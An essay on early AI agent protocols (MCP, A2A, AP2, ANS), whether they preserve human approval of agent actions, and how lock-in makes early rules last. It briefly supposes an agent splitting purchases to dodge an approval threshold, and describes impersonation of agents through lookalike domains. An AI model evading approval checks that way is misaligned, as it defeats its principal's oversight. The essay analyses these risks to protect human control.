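# Early standards for AI agent interoperability, identity and payment, and their lasting effect on human control

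## What agent standards are, who sets them and why human control is at stake

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as calling software or making purchases. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes an agent, whose language model determines what it does next, from an automated workflow, whose steps a programmer fixed beforehand. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for, such as a restaurant whose agent orders fish or someone who tells an agent to find a cheaper internet contract.

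For most useful tasks, an AI agent has to work outside its maker's software. It has to read other companies' databases, assign work to their agents and pay through their networks, so both sides need to agree on the form of their messages. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two systems exchange, and its written form is called a specification. A few technology and payment companies wrote the first widely used protocols for agents from late 2024 onward and have since handed them to industry bodies. Much of the text concerns data formats, but some of it bears on whether a person must approve what an agent does, may approve it, or has no role in the exchange.

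### Personal agents that buy things

Agents that shop for ordinary consumers reached a large public in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, presented the company's personal agent as one that proactively helps people meet their goals. Six weeks later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of the people using Muse shopped with it, spending an average of over $200 per purchase, and in the first week Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. That share would amount to about 2.5 million shoppers if everyone who had set Muse up were using it, but the number of users was probably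 smaller. All these figures are Meta's own account of a new product, given to investors.

OpenAI launched its competing agents, Dots, later in September, at first on personal ChatGPT plans costing $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*) and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts its user connects. It keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as on by default for business customers on the Enterprise plan.

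Dots pause for user approval at some points. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US subscribers approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a Dot finds that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that Dots can now sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager. The approval step is part of OpenAI's product, so OpenAI could loosen it in an update. Whether a standard would prevent that depends on how its specifications are worded.

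### How to read a specification

Specifications use a few capitalized words with fixed meanings that internet engineers agreed on in the 1990s. MUST marks a requirement, and software that violates it does not conform to the specification. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. For example, a specification might say that an application MUST obtain the user's approval before it pays. If the word were SHOULD, an application that paid without asking could still conform, provided its developer had a good reason, and if it were MAY, the developer would not need a reason.

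A specification doesn't have the force of law, so even a requirement marked MUST depends mostly on the receiving system to reject messages that break it. This works well for a missing signature, which software detects at once, but badly for a rule that a person must look at a screen, because the receiving system can't see whether anyone did.

Nearly every layer of the agent standards uses public-key signatures. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If even one digit of a price has changed, the check fails. A successful check shows which key signed the message, but not whose key it is or whether a person read the message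 before signing.

### One errand through the layers

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's manager agent placing an urgent order for an ingredient. Suppose the ingredient is salmon.

The agent first has to learn what is in the cold store, which it does through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects agents to tools and data. The inventory system sits behind an MCP server, a program that lists what an agent can call and describes the inputs and outputs. The application that runs the agent, known as the host, controls the connection and the security boundary around it. Without a common protocol, connecting *N* kinds of agent to *M* systems can take up to *N* × *M* custom adapters. With one, each kind of agent and each system needs a single implementation, so the total falls to *N* + *M*. For 10 kinds of agent and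 50 systems, that is 60 implementations instead of up to 500 adapters. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, credit MCP with addressing this problem but find that trust is much harder to standardize than access. Servers vary in quality, permission models are inconsistent, and companies still rely on their own isolation, auditing and approval steps.

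Next, the manager agent needs a supplier. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), the standard by which agents pass tasks to one another, a supplier's agent can publish an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its skills, how to reach it and what security it requires. The manager agent reads the card and sends a request. It receives either a direct reply or a task with its own identifier. Over several turns, the supplier's agent can quote a price, report progress or suggest trout because the salmon has run out. It can also pause the task until it receives more input or an authorization. It doesn't have to reveal how it makes its decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) advertises that agents can delegate "without a human brokering the handoff". That fairly describes the change in this errand, which a chef and a sales representative used to settle by telephone.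 One of them could rejoin the process when the task pauses for authorization.

The manager agent must also verify that it has reached the real supplier. Agent Cards can carry a signature, which lets the reader check that nobody has altered the card, but a fraudster can sign a card too. IETF's *ANS v2* (2026), a draft specification for naming agents, describes an attacker who registers a web domain resembling a supplier's and obtains a valid certificate for it. The most common kind of certificate proves only that somebody controls the domain. The draft also describes a genuine supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its AI model, while its certificate stays valid. The Agent Name Service (ANS) addresses both cases. As It's FOSS explains, each agent receives a name that combines a domain with a version number, the operator must pass domain checks before the agent gets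 its identity certificate, and a tamper-evident public log records every registration, renewal and revocation.

The supplier, for its part, needs to know whether the agent has the restaurant's authority to order, and up to what amount. For this, A2A relies on existing web schemes such as OAuth, in which a service issues an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use the service within set limits and for a set time. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the passkeys that replace passwords, considers existing schemes a poor fit because they were designed for people who act directly. People may end up sharing their credentials with an agent, and the business on the other side has no reliable way to check who authorized an action, under what conditions and with what limits. Checking becomes harder if the supplier's agent then engages a courier's agent. The series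 of grants that passes authority from a principal to an agent and on to further agents is called the delegation chain, and it may end with a firm the restaurant has never heard of.

The next step is payment, where the Universal Commerce Protocol structures the checkout and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies verifiable proof of authorization in signed records called mandates. Jones and Blount mention no person handling the order between the shortage and the payment. Somebody authorized the purchase, but the example would work equally well whether the owner looked at this particular order or had set a spending rule months before.

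If the wrong fish arrives, the owner will want an audit trail, a record of actions and authorizations that shows what happened and who allowed it. The necessary information is split among several parties. The restaurant can log its own MCP calls, both sides know the identifier of the A2A task, and the mandate documents the payment, but only the supplier can find out why its agent chose trout. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this opacity makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder, and that businesses will need fuller audit trails than A2A alone guarantees. Xiong and six co-authors work at Microsoft, a leading member of the foundation that hosts A2A, so they are unlikely to be criticizing the protocol as competitors.

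A specification at any of these layers can contain an accountability hook, a point in a protocol where an identifiable person must approve an action, can stop it, or is recorded as answerable for it. The pause in an A2A task could be one if a person responds to it. A signed Agent Card is not, because it authenticates an agent's description but doesn't record anyone's approval of an order.

### The main specifications and their hosts

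Anthropic, the AI company, developed MCP internally and published it in November 2024. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software and standards, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body for agent technology with MCP among its three founding projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported more than 10,000 published MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted the protocol although they compete with Anthropic's products. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. A year later A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which had by then grown from fewer than 40 member organizations to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

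Google instead contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which announced the contribution in April 2026 together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard and Google designed to work with AP2. ANS began as a research paper and an internet draft. The domain registrar GoDaddy had a version running before the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to take on the project. The foundation launched it in November with eleven supporting organizations.

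| Specification | What it covers | Originator | Present host | Date of host's announcement | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools and data | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation | 9 December 2025 | In wide use |
| A2A | Passing tasks between agents | Google | Agentic AI Foundation | 17 August 2026 | Version 1.0 since March 2026 |
| AP2 | Proof of authority to pay | Google | FIDO Alliance | 28 April 2026 | Under review and development |
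| ANS | Names and identity for agents | Researchers and GoDaddy | Linux Foundation | 10 November 2026 | Seven documents, in draft |

The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, so three of the four specifications sit under one organization. The four differ considerably in maturity. The Linux Foundation's launch announcement described the Agent Name Service (ANS) specification as formalized, but the project's own site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, labels the published documents drafts under active development. The FIDO Alliance plans to review AP2 and develop it further. The specifications for identity and payment, where a person's name and consent matter most, can still change.

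### Gradual disempowerment

A fish order that no person looks at does little harm. The concern is that most orders, and most other decisions, could come to be made that way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this concern at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions have needed people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them. A business that depends on workers and customers has to offer something to both.

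Without that need, the argument continues, the incentive weakens, even if every law and election stays in place. When AI systems do the work and generate the revenue, people have less to withhold. Deliberate pressure also becomes less effective, since a strike achieves little against an employer that can use machines instead. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in another, because companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying. Competition is enough to drive this process, since a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not. No AI system has to seize power or suddenly become more capable. People might even grow richer for a time while their say in economic decisions shrinks.

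This argument is conceptual, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed an economy or a state that could do without people. Their nearest historical evidence is that states funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, whose taxes they do not need. This evidence is suggestive, but oil states also differ from other states in many other ways.

Agent standards bear on human control because people who take part in a process can use judgment, raise questions or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply rules with discretion and that soldiers can refuse orders. In commerce, a bookkeeper can query an odd invoice and a sales representative can decline a suspicious order. When agents handle both ends of a transaction, those people are absent unless someone designs a role for them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the scale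 of "unsupervised AI spending" as one sign of disempowerment. Payment records would supply that figure almost directly if they separated purchases a person approved from purchases an agent made alone, and without that distinction researchers would have to guess.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the scenario is too mechanical because it includes only feedback that speeds the slide and leaves out the organized opposition, political conflict and changes of mind that powerful technologies have provoked in the past. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. This objection weakens the idea that the outcome is inevitable more than it weakens the proposed mechanism, and Kulveit and colleagues do not quite treat the outcome as inevitable, since they think people can still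 intervene. Jedlička also lists lock-in, in which users keep a standard because the burden of switching outweighs the benefit of a better alternative, among the social processes likely to shape AI's future. If he is right that people can choose how to use a technology and that lock-in can limit later choices, the period in which people are still drafting the standards deserves particular attention.

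### A hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that rules set early in agent protocols can preserve or remove the points where a person decides. For this to matter, a specification's wording has to change what products do, and developers have to follow it even when an approval step loses them sales. The wording also has to last, which depends on how hard a standard becomes to replace once many systems rely on it.

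On the rival view, law, market power and the behavior of AI models matter more than protocols, which mostly put the results of those forces into practice. A legislature can require human approval whatever a specification permits, and a dominant company can add or drop an approval screen on its own. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. A company that earns money on each completed sale has a motive to make approval quick or rare, though it may not act on it. The model's behavior also matters. An agent that checks with its principal before an unusual purchase protects that person even under a permissive protocol, while one that splits a large purchase into small ones can avoid an approval threshold even if the protocol enforces it correctly. Xiong and colleagues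 give the rival view some support. They call MCP a necessary layer for interoperability but not a complete system of governance, and place much of the burden on controls in the host application.

Kulveit and colleagues, however, propose mandatory human oversight as one remedy but expect such legal limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will have strong incentives to hand authority to AI anyway. Those incentives weaken protocol rules at least as much, since a specification carries no penalties. Law and standards may also depend on each other. A court that wants to know who approved a purchase needs a record that names the person, and it has little evidence if the payment standard has no field for the name.

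Approval screens like the one in ChatGPT Wallet would provide a test of the two views if agents became so reliable that asking the user felt like a nuisance. If the screens survive mainly where a specification makes approval a MUST, early wording matters a great deal. If they appear and disappear as liability rules and commercial interests change, regardless of the wording, the rival view is closer to the truth, and people who care about human control would do better to work on legislation than on standards.

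## How a technical standard becomes costly to replace

An approval rule in a 2026 protocol will matter in 2036 only if developers still use that protocol or have copied the rule into its successor. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to explain why people stay with a standard when a better one is available. Their main explanation is increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more attractive to the next user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the example of the telephone, whose value to each owner depends on how many others have one. The effect can also be indirect, as when programmers write more software for a popular computer, which attracts more buyers. MCP also benefits indirectly, because agent developers support it to reach the existing servers, and businesses publish servers to reach the existing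 agents.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. The first drivers choose more or less at random. Once one side gets ahead, everyone else has good reason to use it too. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. Paying a few drivers to change sides afterwards would cause collisions without changing which side everyone else uses.

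### The adoption rule

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, presents a model in which newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between two designs. If every newcomer gains equally from each earlier adopter, the payoffs in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* reduce to a single rule. A newcomer picks A over B when

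a_A + r × n_A > a_B + r × n_B

Here a is what a design is worth on its own, n is the number of adopters it already has, and r is the benefit that each of them brings. Rearranging the terms gives the lead that A needs:

n_A − n_B > (a_B − a_A) / r

Suppose B has an accountability hook and is worth 10 to a newcomer, while A lacks one and is worth 8. If r is 0.001, A needs a lead of 2 / 0.001, or 2,000 adopters, to offset the difference. Beyond that point, even newcomers who prefer B choose A, and each choice increases A's lead.

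A could build up such a lead by arriving first, or by luck if adopters' tastes differ. Arthur's model has two groups of equal size whose members arrive in random order. In this example, half the newcomers prefer B by 2 points, as above, while the other half find approval steps a nuisance and prefer A by 1 point. The second group chooses B only when B is more than 1,000 adopters ahead. Until either design gets far enough ahead to win over both groups, the lead rises and falls at random. From a level start, A's chance of winning is about 1,000 in 3,000, or one in three. If A starts with 1,000 adopters and B with none, A's chance rises to two in three, although neither design has changed.

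The model also shows why small incentives fail late in the process. Once A leads by 10,000, its network advantage is worth 10 points, while B's better design is worth only 2, so a regulator would have to offer each newcomer a subsidy worth more than 8 points to choose B. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the dominant technology, which makes it hard to keep both in use.

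Real protocols differ from this model in ways that mostly weaken lock-in. Katz and Shapiro assume that the benefit of each additional user shrinks toward zero as a network grows, which is more plausible than a constant r because the ten-thousandth MCP server probably matters less to an agent than the tenth. Arthur finds that two technologies can share a market if their returns level off. Adopters in his model also choose once and stay with their choice, whereas an agent developer can support two protocols at once. His adopters are all small, but some real adopters are large. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced on 26 March 2025 that his company would add MCP to its products. A decision like that moves more users than thousands of independent choices, and a similar decision could move them away again.

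### Expectations and compatibility

People often have to choose a standard before they know how popular it will become. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers form expectations about the size of each network, and then firms compete for sales. An equilibrium requires those expectations to prove correct, but more than one outcome can meet that condition. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the firm does become dominant. A long list of corporate supporters can therefore help a standard before anyone has built much with it.

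If users of A and B can exchange messages freely, both designs give access to the same total network, so the adopter terms cancel and B wins by 10 to 8, however many more adopters A has. Agents that can translate between protocols might therefore weaken lock-in. But the translation has to preserve the hook. If A has no field for the name of the person who approved a purchase, a message passing from B to A loses that name.

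Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favor it. OpenAI's adoption of MCP, a competitor's protocol, looks like an exception, probably in part because neither company sells MCP and both gain when their agents can reach more tools. They may be less willing to support compatibility in payment approvals or customer identity, where the connection to the customer is part of what they sell.

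### QWERTY and the dispute about harmful lock-in

The usual example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a printer who spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Remington's mechanics completed the layout in 1873 by moving the R to the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines soon avoided the jamming, and some had a more sensible layout, but by the mid-1890s the industry was moving toward QWERTY.

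David attributes the persistence of Remington's keyboard layout to touch typing, which teachers developed on it in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adopted the layout typists already knew. Agent standards may persist for a similar reason. Software is becoming cheap to rewrite, but the habits and agreements of banks, insurers and certifiers could keep a standard in place.

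David also believed that the market had chosen the wrong keyboard. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite gave Dvorak an advantage of roughly 2% to 6%, far below the 20% to 40% in an Apple advertisement that David quotes. The Navy figure also undercuts David's argument that employers had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another firm. If that figure were right, an employer would have recovered the cost once the typist had stayed ten days.

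Five years later, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, distinguished three claims that writers on lock-in often treat as one. An early choice may persist and do no harm, because the alternatives were no better. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or people may know of a better alternative whose benefits exceed the cost of switching, and still fail to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this last case as a market failure, and they consider it rare because an avoidable loss gives someone a reason to organize a change. If organizing the change would cost more than it gained, they consider keeping the existing choice efficient.

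Much of the case for early agent standards still holds despite this criticism, because it depends only on early rules lasting, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider common. But they do undermine the assumption that a bad rule will survive just because it came first. If a payment standard caused heavy fraud losses, for example, banks would have a strong motive to replace it.

Approval rules are a harder test for Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, since the people who choose a protocol may not be the ones who suffer from its omissions. A developer who picks a standard without an approval field saves some work and perhaps gains some sales, while the cost may fall on a customer whose agent overspends. Liebowitz and Margolis recognize that missing markets and coordination failures can cause inefficiency, but the difficulty here is that nobody earns money by organizing a switch to another standard.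 To demonstrate harmful lock-in, someone would still have to identify a better standard that was available, show that its benefits exceeded the cost of switching, and explain why users stayed. The oldest of the main agent standards is about two years old, so there has hardly been time for such a case to develop.

### Translation, coordination and trust

Leaving a standard takes three kinds of work. The first is translation, which means rewriting software to produce and read the new messages. The second is coordination, which means getting others to move at about the same time. The third is rebuilding whatever the parties need before they will trust the new messages, such as credentials, certification and rules about who bears a loss.

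The earlier numbers show why coordination can matter more than translation. Suppose 10,000 businesses use A, and each gets 8 points from the design and 10 from the network, for a total of 18. A business that moves to B alone gets about 10, but if all of them move, each gets 20. If rewriting the software takes 1 point off each business's total, moving together is worthwhile, but no business would move first. If it takes off 3 points, they should all stay with A, and Liebowitz and Margolis would be right to see no failure in that.

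In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled how firms choose between keeping an old standard and adopting a new one. In their model, identical firms all switch when they know that all of them would gain. When each is unsure what the others want, every firm may wait for another to go first, and the industry can stay with the old standard even though all of them would have preferred to switch. Railways faced a similar problem with track gauge. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, as *Path Dependence* explains, so a company that relaid its own track alone would have cut itself off from its neighbors.

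The internet's addressing system shows how long it can take to replace a standard. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) uses 32-bit addresses, so there can be only about 4.3 billion of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, published its first specification for a successor, IPv6, in December 1995. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, so there is no practical danger of running out. Thirty years later, in late 2025, Google found that a little under half of its users connected over IPv6.

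The incompatibility between the two versions has delayed IPv6 more than translation cost has, since the major operating systems have supported IPv6 for many years. The versions can't communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 must also keep IPv4, or run a translator, for as long as it needs to reach anyone who has only IPv4. Early adopters therefore paid to operate both and gained little at first. Engineers also found a way to let a whole household or company share one IPv4 address, which made the address shortage less urgent. The slow pace may well have been efficient for many individual networks, but the address length chosen around 1980 still constrains the internet.

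IPv6 required relatively little new trust, because nobody had to agree on who pays for a fraudulent address. A new payment standard would require much more, since merchants, banks and card networks would have to agree on what counts as proof of authorization and who is liable when that proof is wrong. Payment standards for agents could therefore become harder to replace than standards for connecting agents to tools, even with far fewer users.

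### Keeping a standard open to change

Specifications usually provide for their own revision, but those provisions can stop working, a problem engineers call ossification. Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly explain how this happens in RFC 9170, *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Internet Architecture Board, 2021). Developers test their software against the messages they receive. If a field has contained the same value for years, some products will come to depend on that value and fail when it changes, even though the specification permits the change.

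Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections, can no longer use the version field that was meant to make upgrades possible. A TLS connection opens with a version number, and a server that knows only older versions should respond by offering one of those. When engineers tested version 1.3, some servers and network devices broke the connection instead. The designers had to leave the old version field at the value for 1.2 and put the real number in an extension.

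Version numbers help keep a standard changeable by letting two systems agree on the newest rules that both support. But they also let a system that supports only an old version keep the other on it. For example, if a new version requires human approval and a large merchant supports only the old one, the agent's developer must accept the old rules or lose the sale.

Extension points let later designers add information. Older software normally ignores additions it doesn't recognize, which makes extensions easy to introduce but also lets a receiver ignore a newly added approval record. Some formats solve this by letting the sender mark an extension as critical, so that a receiver that doesn't understand it must reject the message. An accountability feature added late would need this kind of marking to keep older software from ignoring it.

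The third feature is a replaceable algorithm. A signed message can include an identifier for its signature method, so developers can substitute a stronger method without redesigning the rest of the message.

RFC 9170 recommends frequent use as the best way to keep a protocol's extension features usable. Some web browsers deliberately send meaningless values in TLS extension fields, so that a server that can't handle unfamiliar values fails early, while it is still easy to fix. Similarly, an optional field for the approver's name in an agent standard may not stay usable if nobody fills it in. By the time a legislature requires the name, some payment systems might reject any message that contains it. Making a standard easy to change can also weaken human control, because an approval rule that is easy to add is usually easy to remove.

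### How entrenched the agent protocols are

The published figures show wide interest in MCP and A2A but are much less informative about how many businesses depend on them. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* collects several counts, including Anthropic's own figures for MCP servers and downloads, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) likewise reported its own membership.

| Measure | Figure | Date | What it leaves open |
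|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | More than 10,000 | December 2025 | How often agents use them for real work |
| Monthly downloads of MCP development kits | 97 million | December 2025 | How many separate users there are |
| A2A partner organizations | More than 150 | July 2025 | Whether partners run A2A in daily business |
| Developers who starred A2A on GitHub | About 21,900 | February 2026 | Whether they have built anything with it |
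| Agentic AI Foundation members | 146 | 24 February 2026 | Which of the foundation's projects they use |

Download counts are especially easy to misread because automated systems often fetch the same package each time they test a program, so one busy team can generate thousands of downloads a month. To measure dependence, researchers would need to know how many transactions would stop if a protocol disappeared, how many contracts name it, and how many credentials work only with it. The figures cited here are also old for such a young field, and the foundation has grown considerably since February.

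Some evidence suggests that the trust layer is still underdeveloped. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports a finding by the security firm Astrix that 53% of MCP servers rely on static credentials, such as fixed keys, instead of OAuth. That is poor security, but it also means that many operators have not yet built much around MCP that would be expensive to replace. The same article concludes that MCP is not yet as entrenched as CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which has 4 million developers and 15 years of accumulated software libraries.

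The rules for human participation are even less settled. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal assessment from January, lists how to keep humans in the loop among the open questions for standards writers. Its author wants a person to confirm any payment for a restaurant booking, but worries that standardized prompts could tire users. He sees little need to standardize communication between people and their own agents, which would leave each product's maker to design the approval screen.

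On this evidence, MCP would already be hard to replace as the common way to connect tools, mainly because competing AI companies support it. A2A would be easier to replace, and the identity and payment standards would be the easiest because they are still unfinished.

### A forced change of signatures

A security problem can lead users to reconsider a standard they would otherwise keep. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now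 plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear from their statement whether these include any signature method used in an agent protocol.

Agent protocols may have to change their signatures anyway, because the wider migration has accelerated. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies had backed US government guidance to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. They included Google and Microsoft, which are both closely involved in agent standards. A shared threat and a government request can evidently make coordination easier, which the slow exhaustion of internet addresses did not do.

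Signatures will probably take longer to replace. The IETF reported in an August 2026 notice that post-quantum methods for establishing shared encryption keys had reached deployment, but that methods for authentication, which signatures provide, lagged well behind. Signatures in NIST's main post-quantum signature standard take more than 2,000 bytes, compared with 64 for some common older kinds, so they could cause trouble for software that expects short ones. Organizations that issue credentials and those that check them also have to upgrade together.

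If developers have to revise signed payment records for this reason, they could add a field for the approving person at the same time and avoid a second round of rewriting and coordination. Whether they do depends partly on how easily the original design lets them replace the signature algorithm. If it is easy, they can change the signature and leave the rest of the record as it was, still without an approval field. A deadline in 2027 makes this narrower change more likely, since an argument about human approval could delay an urgent security fix.

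## How earlier communication standards distributed power

Since at least 1980, scholars have argued that the design of a technical system is political because it helps determine who can do what to whom. By this argument, leaving the approving person out of a payment record is a political choice, even if it looks like a purely technical one. Critics reply that laws, institutions and markets mostly determine who has such power. The history of telephone and internet standards offers evidence for both sides. Engineers and legislators have several times deliberately built values such as privacy or police access into standards, and some of those features lasted for decades while others failed within a few years.

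### Bridges and tomato harvesters

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. He argues that some technologies require a particular kind of authority no matter who builds them. His example is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command. More often, a designer could have chosen differently, and the choice settles a question that people would otherwise have argued about. Agent protocols are flexible in this way, since a payment message can work with or without a person's approval.

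Winner's best-known example concerns Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. About 200 low overpasses crossed the parkways on Long Island, some with nine feet of clearance at the curb, while a bus stood twelve feet tall. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography, argues that Moses specified low bridges to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. The bridges would keep excluding buses even if no one enforced a rule or remembered the reason.

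*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) reports that parkways throughout the United States prohibited buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, with apparently one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Ordinary roads also crossed Long Island, and the evidence for Moses's motive consists of two conversations that Caro had, one of them almost half a century after the event. So it seems that the legal ban accounts for most of the exclusion of buses that Winner attributes to the low bridges. The bridges could still have kept buses out after the ban ended, though, because New York could have lifted the ban by changing a regulation but would then have had to rebuild the bridges.

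Winner's less famous account of the mechanical tomato harvester is probably more useful here, because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although output rose, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester was not the only cause, since growers also lost their Mexican guest workers when a federal program ended in 1964. Nobody has accused the developers of wanting to concentrate the industry. Similarly, someone who leaves an approval field out of a protocol is more likely to be saving work than trying to disempower anyone.

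Winner also argues that societies have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as equipment, investment and habit build up around the early decisions. Economists describe lock-in in a similar way, but Winner is concerned with authority as well as efficiency. His own example suggests that some freedom remains. Engineers later added electronic sorters to the harvester, which Winner thinks again changed the balance of wealth and power in California farming.

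### Code, names and addresses

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied a similar argument to software in *Code version 2.0* (2006), which treats code as one of the forces that regulate behavior, alongside law, social norms and markets. A statute can punish people for entering a site they have no right to use, whereas software can keep them out. One of his examples is digital identification. In one possible design, people hand over the equivalent of a whole wallet, and the website can take any information in it. In another, they reveal only the relevant fact, such as being over 18. Both designs can let the authorities trace an action to a person, but the second leaves people much more privacy. Lessig argues that the values of those who guide the design determine which one people get.

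Governments can also influence code, but they do not always succeed. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for the government. The administration considered banning other encryption, then tried subsidizing Clipper to make it the cheapest option. Most potential users rejected the chip because they doubted its quality and distrusted its secret development, and many opposed any encryption scheme directed by the government.

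Lessig nevertheless expects governments to gain influence as companies take over from volunteers and academics, because a company with money at stake will usually obey the law. Export controls could not stop enthusiasts from copying encryption software, but they did discourage companies such as Netscape and IBM from building it into their products. In 1998 Cisco announced a router that encrypted traffic but could turn the encryption off at the government's command. Large companies also write most of the agent standards. If Lessig is right, a legislature that wanted agents to seek human approval could bring this about by regulating a few of those companies. That would support the rival view that law matters more than a protocol's original wording.

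Galloway (2004) argues in *Protocol* that the internet's founding principle is control, not freedom, and that this control lies in the protocols that make connection and disconnection possible. Galloway uses "protocol" broadly enough to include traffic lights and grocery queues, which also direct people without giving them orders. *Alexander Galloway's Protocol*, a summary of the book, singles out two internet technologies as political. TCP/IP, the basic rules for moving data, lets any two machines communicate without a central operator. The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses, is a hierarchy with a small set of root servers at the top. Galloway points out that whoever controls the root could make a whole country's names stop working.

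Ukraine asked for almost exactly that after Russia's invasion in 2022, when it requested the removal of Russian domains such as .ru from the root. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, refused because it said its role was technical and it had to remain neutral. The protocol made it possible to disconnect a country, but an institution decided whether to do it. Galloway's main observation still holds, because without a hierarchy there would have been no central body for Ukraine to ask.

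In *Protocol Politics* (2009), a study of the choice of IPv6, internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis argues that unelected protocol designers make public policy, because their decisions distribute scarce resources and affect civil liberties. Early IPv6 designs, for example, let a device form the second half of its address from a hardware identifier. That half stayed the same when someone carried a laptop from home to a café, so websites could recognize the laptop in both places. In 2001 the IETF published a fix that used temporary random values instead, and the major operating systems eventually turned it on by default. The fix was fairly easy because a device could change its own address without anyone else's agreement. Adding a field to payment records naming the person who approved the payment would be harder, because merchants and banks would also have to read it.

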